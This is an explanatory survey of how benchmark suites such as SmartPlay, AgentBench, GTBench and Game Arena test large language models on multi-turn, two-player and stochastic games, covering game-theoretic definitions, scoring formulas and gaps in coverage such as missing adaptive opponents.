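# Benchmarking large language models in multi-turn, two-player and stochastic games: what existing suites cover and what they leave out

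## What makes a game multi-turn, two-player or stochastic

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to prompts by generating text. Researchers also test them as agents, which means the model must choose a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Games suit these tests because their rules are exact and scoring them takes little subjective judgment. Researchers use a benchmark suite to compare models on a collection of such tasks, with set rules for running and scoring them. A harness is the code and prompts that show a model the game, read its moves and handle illegal ones.

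Two games that researchers recently gave to the same models show how much the demands can differ. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave the puzzle to six models at rising levels of difficulty. At the fourth level, every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely.

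Both of those models also played in the ten-model tournament of two-player poker described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Over about 180,000 hands each, Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 10.1, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9, although working alone it had solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The harnesses and fields of competitors differed, so these figures do not measure how much harder poker is, but they do show that success at one is a poor guide to success at the other. In the puzzle the same correct list of moves works every time, whereas in poker the cards change from hand to hand, each player sees only some of them, and the players compete for the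 same chips.

### Episodes, turns and the horizon

An episode is one play of a game or task, from start to final score. A turn is one exchange within it, in which the harness shows the model the situation and the model replies. The horizon is the number of decisions a player makes in an episode.

The rules of the Tower of Hanoi determine its shortest possible horizon. To move *n* disks, the player must first move the upper *n* − 1 aside, then move the largest, then put the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how quickly small error rates make long tasks fail. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent,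 it completes *L* steps without a mistake with probability *pᴸ*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that probability is about 36% for ten disks and practically zero for twenty.

Real errors are not always so evenly spread. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found low error rates at every step of the Tower of Hanoi, but in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places, failures were concentrated in a few hard steps where OpenAI's o4-mini went wrong more than half the time. The formula also treats any error as the end of the attempt. That is fair for a puzzle whose checker rejects any illegal move, but too harsh for chess or poker, where a weak move hurts a player's chances but play continues.

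Whether a game is multi-turn depends partly on the harness. Utsho and colleagues asked for all the moves in one reply, so even a thousand-move solution took a single turn. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played the same puzzle one move at a time, while a program blocked illegal moves and reported the new arrangement after each legal one. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote out the full solution, even though they no longer had to keep track of the disks. The failures coincided with loops in which a model kept returning to arrangements it had already visited. The study ran each setting only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

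In poker, an episode can be a single hand or many. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues group hands into episodes of 100. Chip stacks reset after every hand, but the model keeps a text record of all earlier hands in the episode, including the opponent's private cards, which the harness reveals after each hand. A model can therefore notice that its opponent folds too often and act on it. *PokerSkill* (2026), which gives models a written library of poker advice, keeps the conversation only within a single hand, which is too short for a model to learn such habits. The number of decisions per hand also varies. A player who folds at once makes one, while a player who stays in may make half a dozen.

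### One decision-maker, then two

The standard model of a one-player task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, a state is an arrangement of the disks, and ten disks have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, arrangements. An action moves one top disk, and each legal action leads to its result with probability 1. A one-player dice game fits the same model, but an action can lead to several states, each with a probability below 1. In both cases the environment's rules stay fixed, so there is a best way to play, and a solver (a program that computes optimal or near-optimal play) can in principle find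 it.

A second player with its own goal upsets this. What follows action *a* now depends also on the reply *b*. Suppose that both players see the whole state and that the opponent chooses *b* with probability π(b | s, a). The first player then in effect faces the rule

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

A fixed opponent is a program whose strategy π does not change between evaluations, so it becomes part of the environment and the game is again a Markov decision process. An adaptive opponent changes π in response to what the other player does, which also changes the best move. In *GTBENCH*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe play between two participants as a Markov decision process, but this is accurate only from one player's side and only while the other player's strategy is fixed.

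Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the best reply to someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each is paper, which earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. But a player who always chooses paper will lose every round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors, and any other fixed choice can be exploited in the same way. A player can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions with set probabilities. Picking each option a third of the time averages zero whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by deviating alone, and game theorists call such a set of strategies an equilibrium.

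Equilibrium play is safe, but it forgoes gains from an opponent's mistakes. The equilibrium player also averages zero against the opponent who favours rock, whereas playing paper would have earned a quarter point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues address this trade-off in their poker prompt by instructing the model to start from game-theoretically optimal play and deviate only to exploit the opponent's habits. Their results also show how much a score can depend on the opponent. GPT-5 mini finished last overall by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings but finished third in total winnings, because it won very heavily in those three.

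Many two-player games are not zero-sum. In a negotiation, both sides may do better with a deal than without one, so we can't tell for certain from a model's own reward whether it outplayed the other side.

### Chance, hidden information and sampling

Papers on game-playing models often conflate three sources of uncertainty. Two of them, chance moves and hidden information, belong to the rules of the game, and a game can have either, both or neither. A chance move is an event decided at random, such as a dice roll or a card deal. Hidden information is any fact about the state of the game that at least one player cannot see.

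| | Nothing hidden | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| **No chance moves** | Chess | Stratego |
| **Chance moves** | Backgammon | Poker |

A game can have random events, hidden information, or both. In backgammon, both players see the whole board and every roll, but neither knows what the next roll will be. In Stratego, each player sets out forty pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent, and nothing random happens after that. Poker has both, because the cards are dealt at random and each player's private cards are hidden from the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors, like Stratego, has only hidden information, since each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

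Researchers need the two mixed cases, backgammon and Stratego, to separate the effects of chance and hidden information. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues classify their games by chance and information, but their two-player games are chess and poker, which differ on both. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and eighth of ten at poker. The drop might come from the random deals, the hidden cards or something else about poker, such as the betting, and comparing these two games is not enough to tell which. Duan and colleagues cover a wider range of games and mark each one separately for chance and hidden information. However, their summary of results groups games with either feature together as "incomplete and probabilistic scenarios". It reports that models almost always failed against a simple search program in games with neither feature, but stayed competitive in the combined group. This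 may not mean that models handle uncertainty well, since luck also narrows the gap between strong and weak players.

The third source of randomness is the model itself. A language model draws each piece of text according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different moves. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable continuation, and at 1 it draws from its unaltered probabilities. In 2024 Duan and colleagues set it to 0.2. Researchers often can't choose the temperature of newer models. The poker agents in *PokerSkill* ran at 1.0 because the interfaces for extended reasoning required it, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that GPT-5's temperature is fixed at 1 by design.

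Sampling makes a model's results vary even when the game involves no chance. Pushkin and Abbé averaged 25 to 50 runs for each model and method on their two puzzles. With eleven pieces a side in Checkers Jumping, o4-mini succeeded in 14% of runs when it handled each step in a separate call. The outcome varied even though the puzzle, instructions and model were the same in every run, so a single run would not have been enough to estimate the success rate.

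Chance moves, sampling and hidden information affect a score in different ways. Chance moves and sampling both add noise, but a researcher can repeat the same dice or the same deal and has no such control over what the model samples. Hidden information changes what good play is without adding noise of its own. A player whose actions always match its cards reveals them, which is why poker, like rock-paper-scissors, rewards mixed strategies. Sampling is not the same as a mixed strategy, because a model asked for rock, paper or scissors at temperature 1 will vary its answers, but nothing ensures that it gives each of them a third of the time.

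### Shapley's stochastic games

The term "stochastic game" comes from Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) and has a narrower meaning in game theory than in most benchmark papers. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe the general model as a game that is in one of finitely many states at each stage. Every player chooses an action, and the state and actions together determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley's own version has two players with opposed interests who both know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously, and every round has some chance of ending the game.

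Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sets this out in symbols, which a slightly simpler notation can carry. Let *k* be the current state, *i* the first player's action and *j* the second's. The second player pays the first an amount a(k, i, j), which may be negative. The game then moves to state *l* with probability p(l | k, i, j) or ends with probability s(k, i, j), which is always greater than zero. One of these must happen, so

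Σ_l p(l | k, i, j) + s(k, i, j) = 1.

The stopping probability keeps the totals finite. If no payment exceeds *M* and the game has at least probability *s* of ending after each round, the expected total cannot exceed *M* + (1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *s*)²*M* + …, which equals *M*/*s*. For example, rock-paper-scissors with one point per win and a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each round is a stochastic game with a single state, and a player's expected total is at most 10 points.

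What a position is worth follows from a single equation. Write v(k) for the expected total that the first player can secure from state *k*, and val[·] for what that player can secure in a one-round game by using the best mixed strategy. Then

v(k) = val[ a(k, i, j) + Σ_l p(l | k, i, j) · v(l) ].

The value of an action is its immediate payoff plus the expected value of the states it may lead to. The equation can be solved by starting with any guess for the values, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − s, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution. The proof also shows that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. If only one player has choices to make, the same equation describes the best policy in a Markov decision process. Fink later proved that equilibria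 also exist in games with more players and payoffs that need not sum to zero, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

In most board games, players alternate. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* treats such games as a special case of stochastic games, in which each state belongs to one player and only that player chooses. Backgammon fits this description. Chess also fits under later versions of the definition, which drop the requirement that every round might be the last; its transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. Poker does not fit, because neither player knows the full state. Benchmark papers use a looser sense, the one that matters when comparing suites, in which a stochastic game is any game with chance moves. They therefore sort these games almost the other way round, with poker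 as stochastic and chess as deterministic.

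## What SmartPlay and AgentBench contain

SmartPlay and AgentBench, both released in 2023, were among the first suites to test language models as agents on a wide range of tasks. Five of SmartPlay's six games involve randomness, and one of them allows up to 10,000 steps per episode. AgentBench includes a two-player card game with hidden information. Both suites are still close to single-player, since SmartPlay has no real opponent and AgentBench's only opponent is a simple program.

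### SmartPlay's six games

Every game in *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) runs as text. The harness gives the model a manual, a description of the current situation and a record of its most recent steps. It first prompts the model to think through its next action, then prompts it to pick one from a list.

The simplest game is a two-armed bandit, in which the model chooses between two slot machines, each with its own hidden probability of paying out. Each pull either earns a set reward or loses the same amount, and the model has 50 pulls to find the better machine and profit from it. Rock-paper-scissors, played against a program, also lasts 50 rounds. The reported Tower of Hanoi tests used three disks, which can be solved in seven moves, so the limit of 30 leaves room for mistakes.

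The other three games take place in simulated worlds. In Messenger, the player must fetch a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding enemies. The manual and the game often use different words for the same thing, so the player has to work out matches such as the "whale" in the manual being the fish on the map. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies, and also has to eat, drink and sleep. In the Minecraft task, the player only has to find a certain kind of terrain, such as a forest, by choosing directions for a hand-coded agent that does the walking.

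Wu and colleagues rate how far each game tests nine abilities, one of which is "understanding the odds". For this ability, they rate a game as having no randomness, some randomness, or randomness as its core. The table lists these ratings with the episode limits, the recommended number of trials and the ratings for planning.

| Game | Most steps per episode | Trials | Randomness | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
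| Two-armed bandit | 50 | 20 | Core of the game | Under 5 steps |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 50 | 20 | Core of the game | Under 5 steps |
| Tower of Hanoi | 30 | 10 | None | Several goals at once |
| Messenger | 4 to 128 | 100 | Some | 5 or more steps |
| Crafter | 10,000 | 10 | Some | Several goals at once |
| Minecraft | 200 | 20 | Some | Under 5 steps |

Only the Tower of Hanoi has no randomness. In Crafter and Minecraft, some of the randomness comes from the world, because a program generates a new one each time.

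The two games built around chance are among those that need the least planning. Neither the slot machines nor the rock-paper-scissors program changes in response to the player, so a 50-round episode repeats the same one-step decision 50 times, and only the player's knowledge changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *AgentRL* that a decision process with a single step reduces to a multi-armed bandit. These two games therefore have a fairly long horizon, but they don't test whether a model can plan through uncertain events, as a backgammon player must. Crafter comes closer, because the player has to pursue several goals in a partly random world.

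Crafter's limit of 10,000 steps, however, is a poor guide to how long its episodes lasted. At each step, the score increases by the number of achievements unlocked so far, so a player who unlocked a single achievement early and survived to the end would score nearly 10,000. The human players averaged 2,680, and the better of two GPT-4 versions averaged 846. On average, that version's episodes can't have lasted more than about 846 steps after the first achievement, and they would have been much shorter if it unlocked several. The harness also showed the model only the last five steps, so it had no record of where it had found water fifty steps earlier.

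### Why SmartPlay's rock-paper-scissors is not a contest

The rock-paper-scissors program chooses each option with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. The player knows how many points a win earns, which depends on the winning option, and the loser loses as many points as the winner gains. The harness shuffles the probabilities and points among the three options, so a model can't do well just by favoring rock.

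Write p_R, p_P and p_S for the probabilities that the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors, and s_R, s_P and s_S for the points that each option earns when it wins. A draw counts as zero, so the player's average score per round is

- with rock: s_R · p_S − s_P · p_P
- with paper: s_P · p_R − s_S · p_S
- with scissors: s_S · p_P − s_R · p_R

Suppose the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and wins with rock, paper and scissors are worth 1, 2 and 4 points. Rock then averages 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 points a round, paper 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and scissors 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Scissors is the best reply even though the opponent plays rock half the time, because a win with scissors gains four points and a loss to rock loses only one. If every win were worth one point, paper would be best, averaging 0.3.

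The best reply is the same in every round, whatever the player has done before. The game is in effect a three-armed bandit, with fixed odds for each of rock, paper and scissors. It is easier than an ordinary bandit in one respect, because the harness reveals the opponent's choice after each round. The player therefore learns about all three options whichever one it picked, and never has to give up points to explore. A program could do well by counting the opponent's past choices and putting the frequencies into the three formulas.

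With the numbers above, such a program would still wrongly prefer paper to scissors about one time in six after seeing all 50 rounds, because 50 rounds is a small sample. Chance therefore matters a good deal in this game, although the player has nobody to outwit.

Wu and colleagues score the model by the number of rounds in which it chose the option with the highest average payoff, rather than by the points it won. Such an option exists only because the opponent plays a fixed, unbalanced strategy. If the opponent in the example played the equilibrium strategy, with rock four-sevenths of the time, scissors two-sevenths and paper one-seventh, every option would average zero and none would be best.

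In the 2023 results for rock-paper-scissors, the two GPT-4 versions picked the best option in about 39 and 42 of the 50 rounds, against 43 for the human players. In the bandit game they did so in 45 and 44, against 45. Wu and colleagues observed that the commercial models tended to explore first and then exploit the opponent's bias. Some had little success, though. In rock-paper-scissors, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 picked the best option in 17 rounds, about what random choice would give, and Google's Bard did so in 13. The headline results divide each score by the human one, so a random player gets 0.39 and guessing looks like partial skill. The human baseline is also limited, as it comes from three people, including the paper's authors, who played three episodes each.

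All these models are long out of date, but the suite has changed little. Developers last updated SmartPlay's code in April 2024, according to 2025 data from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### AgentBench's eight environments

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) favoured practical computer work in *AgentBench*, partly because they doubted that complex simulators reflect how people use language models. Three of their eight environments involve code or data, three are games in a broad sense, and two involve websites. The table gives their estimate of the number of turns needed to solve one problem. GPT-4's scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, but the measures differ by task.

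| Environment | What the model does | Turns | Test problems | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions and does jobs with typed commands | 8 | 144 | 42.4 |
| Database | Looks up and changes records | 5 | 300 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions by searching a vast network of facts | 15 | 150 | 58.8 |
| Digital card game | Fights a rival team of fish | 30 | 20 | 74.5 |
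| Lateral thinking puzzles | Uncovers a hidden story by asking yes-or-no questions | 25 | 50 | 16.6 |
| Household tasks | Finds and moves objects in a simulated home | 35 | 50 | 78.0 |
| Web shopping | Finds a product that fits a description | 5 | 200 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | Carries out instructions on websites | 10 | 177 | 29.0 |

Most of these tasks fit the usual description of the suite, in that they have one player and take between 5 and 35 turns. Their uncertainty comes mainly from information the model lacks, such as which facts a database of 45 million entities holds, rather than from chance. The puzzles have a second participant, an automated host that is given the story and replies "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". But the host does not compete with the player, so only the card game has an opponent.

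### Aquawar, the card game

Liu and colleagues adapted the card game, Aquawar, from a 2021 agent competition at Tsinghua University. Each player commands four fish from a pool of ten kinds, and every fish starts with 400 health points and 200 attack points. On each turn, a player picks one living fish and uses either a normal attack or that fish's special ability. A normal attack takes 100 health points from one enemy. The spray fish's special ability takes 70 from every enemy, or 280 in total against a full team. Each kind also has a passive ability that takes effect automatically, such as recovering some health after a hit. The player with more living fish at the end wins.

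The players can't see which enemy fish is which. Before acting, a player guesses one enemy fish's identity, and a correct guess reveals that fish and takes 50 points from every living fish on its team. Liu and colleagues tested each model with and without this guessing and averaged the two results.

The hidden information is quite limited. The example prompts give the model the enemy's four kinds of fish, so it only has to work out their order, which has 24 possibilities. The fish's behaviour gives clues, but these are often ambiguous because different kinds share abilities. In the printed example, an enemy that hits the whole team could be either a spray or an eel.

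Aquawar also has chance moves, but only when a team includes a barracuda or a mobula. Each of these fish has a 30% chance of avoiding damage whenever it is attacked. In the example, both teams have a spray, a flame, an eel and a sunfish, so the match has hidden information but no chance moves.

The model plays against a program. Liu and colleagues describe two simple ones. The first picks its actions at random. The second attacks all enemies at once if it can, then looks for a chance to kill a fish with one hit, and otherwise uses special abilities before normal attacks. It responds to the state of the battle but doesn't learn anything about the player, so an approach that beat it in one game would work just as well in the next.

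Because both programs are fixed opponents, Liu and colleagues can treat the whole suite, including the card game, as a task for a single agent. They define it as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the player sees only part of the state.

### What the card game's score measures

The main text of *AgentBench* describes the card game's score as a win rate, but the table listing the tasks calls it a "reward". An appendix gives the formula:

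reward = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate,

where the damage rate is the damage a model inflicts as a share of the enemy's total health. The results fit the formula and rule out a win rate. GPT-4 scored 74.5, but with 20 games a win rate can only move in steps of 5 percentage points. If each of the two versions of the game had its own 20 games, the average would move in steps of 2.5, which doesn't allow 74.5 either.

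The formula also narrows down how often GPT-4 won. Even if it had destroyed all of the enemy's health in every game, it would have needed a win rate of at least (0.745 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 64%. If every win meant wiping out the whole enemy team, the damage rate was at least as high as the win rate, so the win rate was at most 74.5%. GPT-4 thus won roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its games against a weak program, though the margin of error is wide because the sample is so small.

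Many of the other models barely played because they failed to produce valid moves. Across the 27 models in the study, only 51.2% of games ended normally. In 38.5% of games, the model failed to give its move in the required format, and in 10.2% it chose an invalid action. A model had five attempts to produce a legal move before it forfeited. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long instructions needed to explain the rules confused some models.

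For the weaker models, then, the score reflects how well they followed the harness's instructions more than how well they played. Four models scored 0.0, so they can hardly have landed an attack. Two of them were versions of Code Llama, which is Meta's Llama 2 trained further on code. Llama 2 did better at the card game, and Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that training on code might weaken a model's general thinking. But a model that could think well would also score zero if it kept breaking the format.

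The card game had an outsized effect on the final ranking. To make the eight tasks comparable, AgentBench divides each model's score on a task by the average score of all models on that task, then averages the eight results. Many models failed at the card game, so the average was only 12.0 and GPT-4's score of 74.5 became 6.2, its highest on any task. The card game made up only 20 of the 1,091 test problems but contributed almost a fifth of GPT-4's overall score of 4.01.

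Some later work by members of the same team leaves out the card game. In *AgentRL*, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested models on five of the eight tasks: operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and web shopping. They report that open models trained with their method did better on these tasks than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They treat the problem as a single-agent decision process, and none of the five tasks has an opponent.

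### How later papers describe the two suites

Later papers have not always described these task lists accurately. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) distinguished *GameBench*, their suite of nine lesser-known board, card and social games, from SmartPlay and AgentBench by saying that the tasks in those suites "don't involve interaction with other agents".

This is fair to SmartPlay, whose rock-paper-scissors program has no goal and doesn't respond to what the player does. Messenger's enemies and Crafter's zombies are hostile, but they are part of the world rather than players of the game. The statement is wrong about AgentBench, however, because an Aquawar team faces a direct rival that attacks it and, in one version, tries to guess its hidden information. Both versions of this rival are crude programs, but they qualify as agents by the standard of *GameBench*, which includes a player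 that acts at random among the agents it rates. *GameBench* does go further than the earlier suites by also having language models play against each other.

*ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) makes a different mistake by listing Tic-Tac-Toe, alongside the Tower of Hanoi, among SmartPlay's simple games. Wu and colleagues name six games in the original paper, and Tic-Tac-Toe isn't one of them. Microsoft's code repository for *SmartPlay* also gives the number as six. The same passage in *ZeroSumEval* lists Tic-Tac-Toe under two other suites, so the game may have been put in the wrong entry. The error matters because Tic-Tac-Toe is a two-player game with no chance or hidden information, and SmartPlay has no game of that type. The original paper is also inconsistent, since its conclusion lists only five games and omits the Tower of Hanoi.

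### The missing adaptive opponent

Neither suite has an opponent that adapts to the player. SmartPlay tests only whether a model can predict an opponent whose move frequencies never change. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who settles on scissors earns 0.7 points a round, and SmartPlay gives full marks for choosing it 50 times in a row. An adaptive opponent would soon switch to rock, so the player would also have to avoid becoming predictable.

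*Population-Based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* makes rock-paper-scissors a much harder test by using 43 programs that people had entered in tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. Strong programs of this kind typically look for patterns in the other player's past moves. The benchmark measures a player's average winnings and its exploitability, or how much an ideal opponent could win from it. Several learning methods, including some based on language models, learned to play well against many of the programs but lost to the best ones.

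## Which kinds of game later suites include

SmartPlay and AgentBench lacked an opponent that can change how it plays. Most new suites from 2024 on added one, usually another language model. This opponent can respond to what its rival did earlier in a match, but it usually carries nothing over to the next match, because its weights stay fixed and harnesses usually start each match with an empty record.

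The newer suites include many games that combine chance with hidden information, such as poker, but hardly any dice games in which players can see the full state of the game.

### The suites of 2024

GTBench, by Duan and colleagues, contains ten two-player games. Four have neither chance moves nor hidden information: Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4, Nim (taking objects from piles) and Breakthrough (a race to the far side of a board). Four have both: a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation over items, Liar's Dice, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The other two are Pig, a dice game with open scores, and the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to betray each other. Models play against other models and against fixed programs. The program is a search algorithm for most games, and for the Prisoner's Dilemma it copies the opponent's last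 choice.

*LLMArena* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes seven games. Five resemble games in GTBench: Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, an auction, a bargaining game and two-player Texas Hold'em. In the sixth, Hanabi, two copies of the same model cooperate rather than compete, and each sees its partner's cards but not its own. In the seventh, Undercover, four players receive one word and the fifth receives a similar one. They describe their words and vote on who is the odd one out. The model under test always plays the odd one out and GPT-3.5 Turbo always plays the other four, an unusual case of a language model serving as a fixed opponent. Chen and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because they expected GPT-4 to leave other models almost no chance of winning.

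Costarelli and colleagues wanted GameBench to use games that models were unlikely to have studied, so they excluded any with a published strategy guide or an online forum on how to improve. The players were models, a random player and, in a small number of matches, a person. Three of the nine games are labelled non-deterministic: Arctic Scavengers, Two Rooms and a Boom, and Sea Battle. Arctic Scavengers, Two Rooms and a Boom, and Are You the Traitor? are labelled as having hidden information. The labels seem to understate how much the games hide. Codenames and Pit lack the hidden-information label, although in Codenames only one player on each team knows which words belong to which side, and in Pit players trade cards that their rivals can't see.

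Most earlier studies of language models in game theory used two players. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced γ-Bench, which uses ten, all copies of the model under test. In six of its eight games, the players choose simultaneously for 20 rounds. In one of these they try to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, and in another they decide how much to pay into a shared pot. In the other two games, the players take turns. Battle Royale is a shoot-out between players with different levels of accuracy. In the Pirate Game, the senior pirate proposes how to divide some gold and is thrown overboard if the vote fails.

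Much of the unpredictability in γ-Bench comes from the players' own choices. In the El Farol Bar game, ten players each decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most six of them go. At equilibrium, each player goes with a probability of about 60%, so seven or more turn up on about 38% of nights, even though the game has no chance moves. Battle Royale does have chance moves, because a shot may miss. In all of these games, a model plays only with copies of itself, so its score reflects how a group of copies behaves, and it might do better or worse with other players.

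### Larger and more recent collections

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest collection. The paper advertises "57+" environments but also gives a count of 74 (16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more than two). The collection was growing at the time, and the appendix lists 43 two-player games, at least 16 of them marked as not fully implemented. People can also play against the models online, so some opponents can remember earlier games and look for weaknesses. At the time of the paper, 283 models had played online. The leaderboard gives all the human players a single rating under the name "Humanity", which is a useful reference point, although the group of players it covers changes over time.

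Other suites from 2025 are smaller. *Game Reasoning Arena* takes classic games, such as Connect Four and Kuhn poker, from the open-source library OpenSpiel and records the reasoning that models give for their moves. MindGames, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, focuses on inferring what other players are thinking. Its four games are Codenames, Colonel Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields in secret), a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles. Two suites use video games. *lmgame-Bench* has six single-player games, including Tetris and 2048. *Orak* has twelve games, including Street Fighter III and StarCraft II, which are played against an opponent.

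*BotzoneBench* (2026) sets models against fixed programs of graded strength in eight games, ranging from board games with no chance or hidden information to card games with both. In Ricci's *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a war on a 13-by-7 grid, where each sees only what its units and buildings detect. A player can take up to three actions a turn and also send messages, propose a ceasefire or issue an ultimatum. Across 54 matches, models averaged about 49 actions each. The harness generates a new map for every match, but the rules are otherwise largely deterministic.

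*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) uses Ludo, a game with no hidden information in which two to four players roll a die and race four pieces each around a board. Models choose one piece to move in each of 480 separate positions rather than playing whole games, so each episode is a single decision and no opponent responds.

Kaggle's Game Arena started with chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues run with eight players. Two months later, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) described a suite of ten games on the same platform. Five are board games with nothing hidden: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Three are two-player games with hidden information: poker, a bargaining game, and Dark Hex, in which players discover an opponent's stone only when they try to place their own in the same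 spot. The last two, Word Association and the Coin Game, are played between teams of two, with the same model as both members of a team.

### The suites side by side

In the table, "adaptive" includes any language model or person that can react to earlier play within an episode. Simultaneous choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, count as hidden information.

| Suite | Opponent | Players | Chance moves | Hidden information | Typical horizon |
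|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTBench, 2024 | Fixed, adaptive | 2 | 5 of 10 games | 5 of 10 games | 1 in the auction, up to 21 in Connect-4 |
| LLMArena, 2024 | Fixed in Undercover, none in Hanabi, otherwise adaptive | 2, or 5 in Undercover | At least 3 of 7 games | 5 of 7 games | Up to 21 in Connect Four |
| GameBench, 2024 | Fixed, adaptive | 2 or more | 3 of 9 games, by its own labels | 3 of 9 games, by its own labels | Varies |
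| γ-Bench, 2024 | Adaptive | 10 | At least 1 of 8 games | At least 6 of 8 games | 20 rounds in six games |
| TextArena, 2025 | None, adaptive | 1 to 15 | Some games | Many games | Varies |
| *lmgame-Bench*, 2025 | None | 1 | Some games | Some games | Varies |
| *Orak*, 2025 | None, fixed, adaptive | 1 or 2 | Some games | Some games | Varies |
| *Game Reasoning Arena*, 2025 | Fixed, adaptive | Mostly 2 | Some games | Some games | Varies |
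| MindGames, 2025 | Adaptive | 2 or more | Some games | All 4 games | Varies |
| *BotzoneBench*, 2026 | Fixed | 2 or more | Card games | Card games | Varies |
| LudoBench, 2026 | None (single positions) | 2 to 4 on the board | Yes | No | 1 |
| Age of LLM, 2026 | Adaptive | 2 | Mainly the map | Yes | 16 to 23 turns |
| Game Arena, November 2026 | Adaptive | 2, or 2 teams of 2 | Only in games that also hide information | 5 of 10 games | 4 in bargaining, 258 in poker |

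The table includes many games with opponents and many for more than two players. Long horizons are less common than the figure for poker suggests, because that total covers 100 separate hands, with only about 2.6 decisions per player in each. Among Game Arena's other nine games, chess has the longest horizon, at about 42 moves a side.

### Two players, dice and nothing hidden

Rows for whole suites can't show which features occur together in the same game. GTBench, LLMArena and the November version of Game Arena describe their games in enough detail to sort them one by one. Together they have 23 entries for two-player competitive games, and some games appear in more than one suite. Bargaining games count here as having both chance and hidden information, which is how Duan and colleagues classify negotiation.

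| | Nothing hidden | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| **No chance moves** | 11 entries, such as chess and Connect Four | 2 entries: Dark Hex and the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Chance moves** | 1 entry: Pig | 9 entries, such as poker and auctions |

Of the 23 entries, 20 have either both chance and hidden information or neither. Two have hidden information alone, and only one, Pig, has chance alone, as backgammon does. TextArena widens this difference. It adds Stratego and Battleship to the games with hidden information alone, but its clearest addition to the games with chance alone is Pig again. Monopoly would also belong in that group, but it was one of the unfinished games.

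GameBench may offer another candidate in Sea Battle, which Costarelli and colleagues label as non-deterministic but not as hiding information. However, they also class it as cooperative, and Guertler and colleagues describe a game of the same name in which players hide their ships. Among games with more than two players, Battle Royale and Ludo combine chance with open information, but LudoBench uses Ludo only for isolated decisions.

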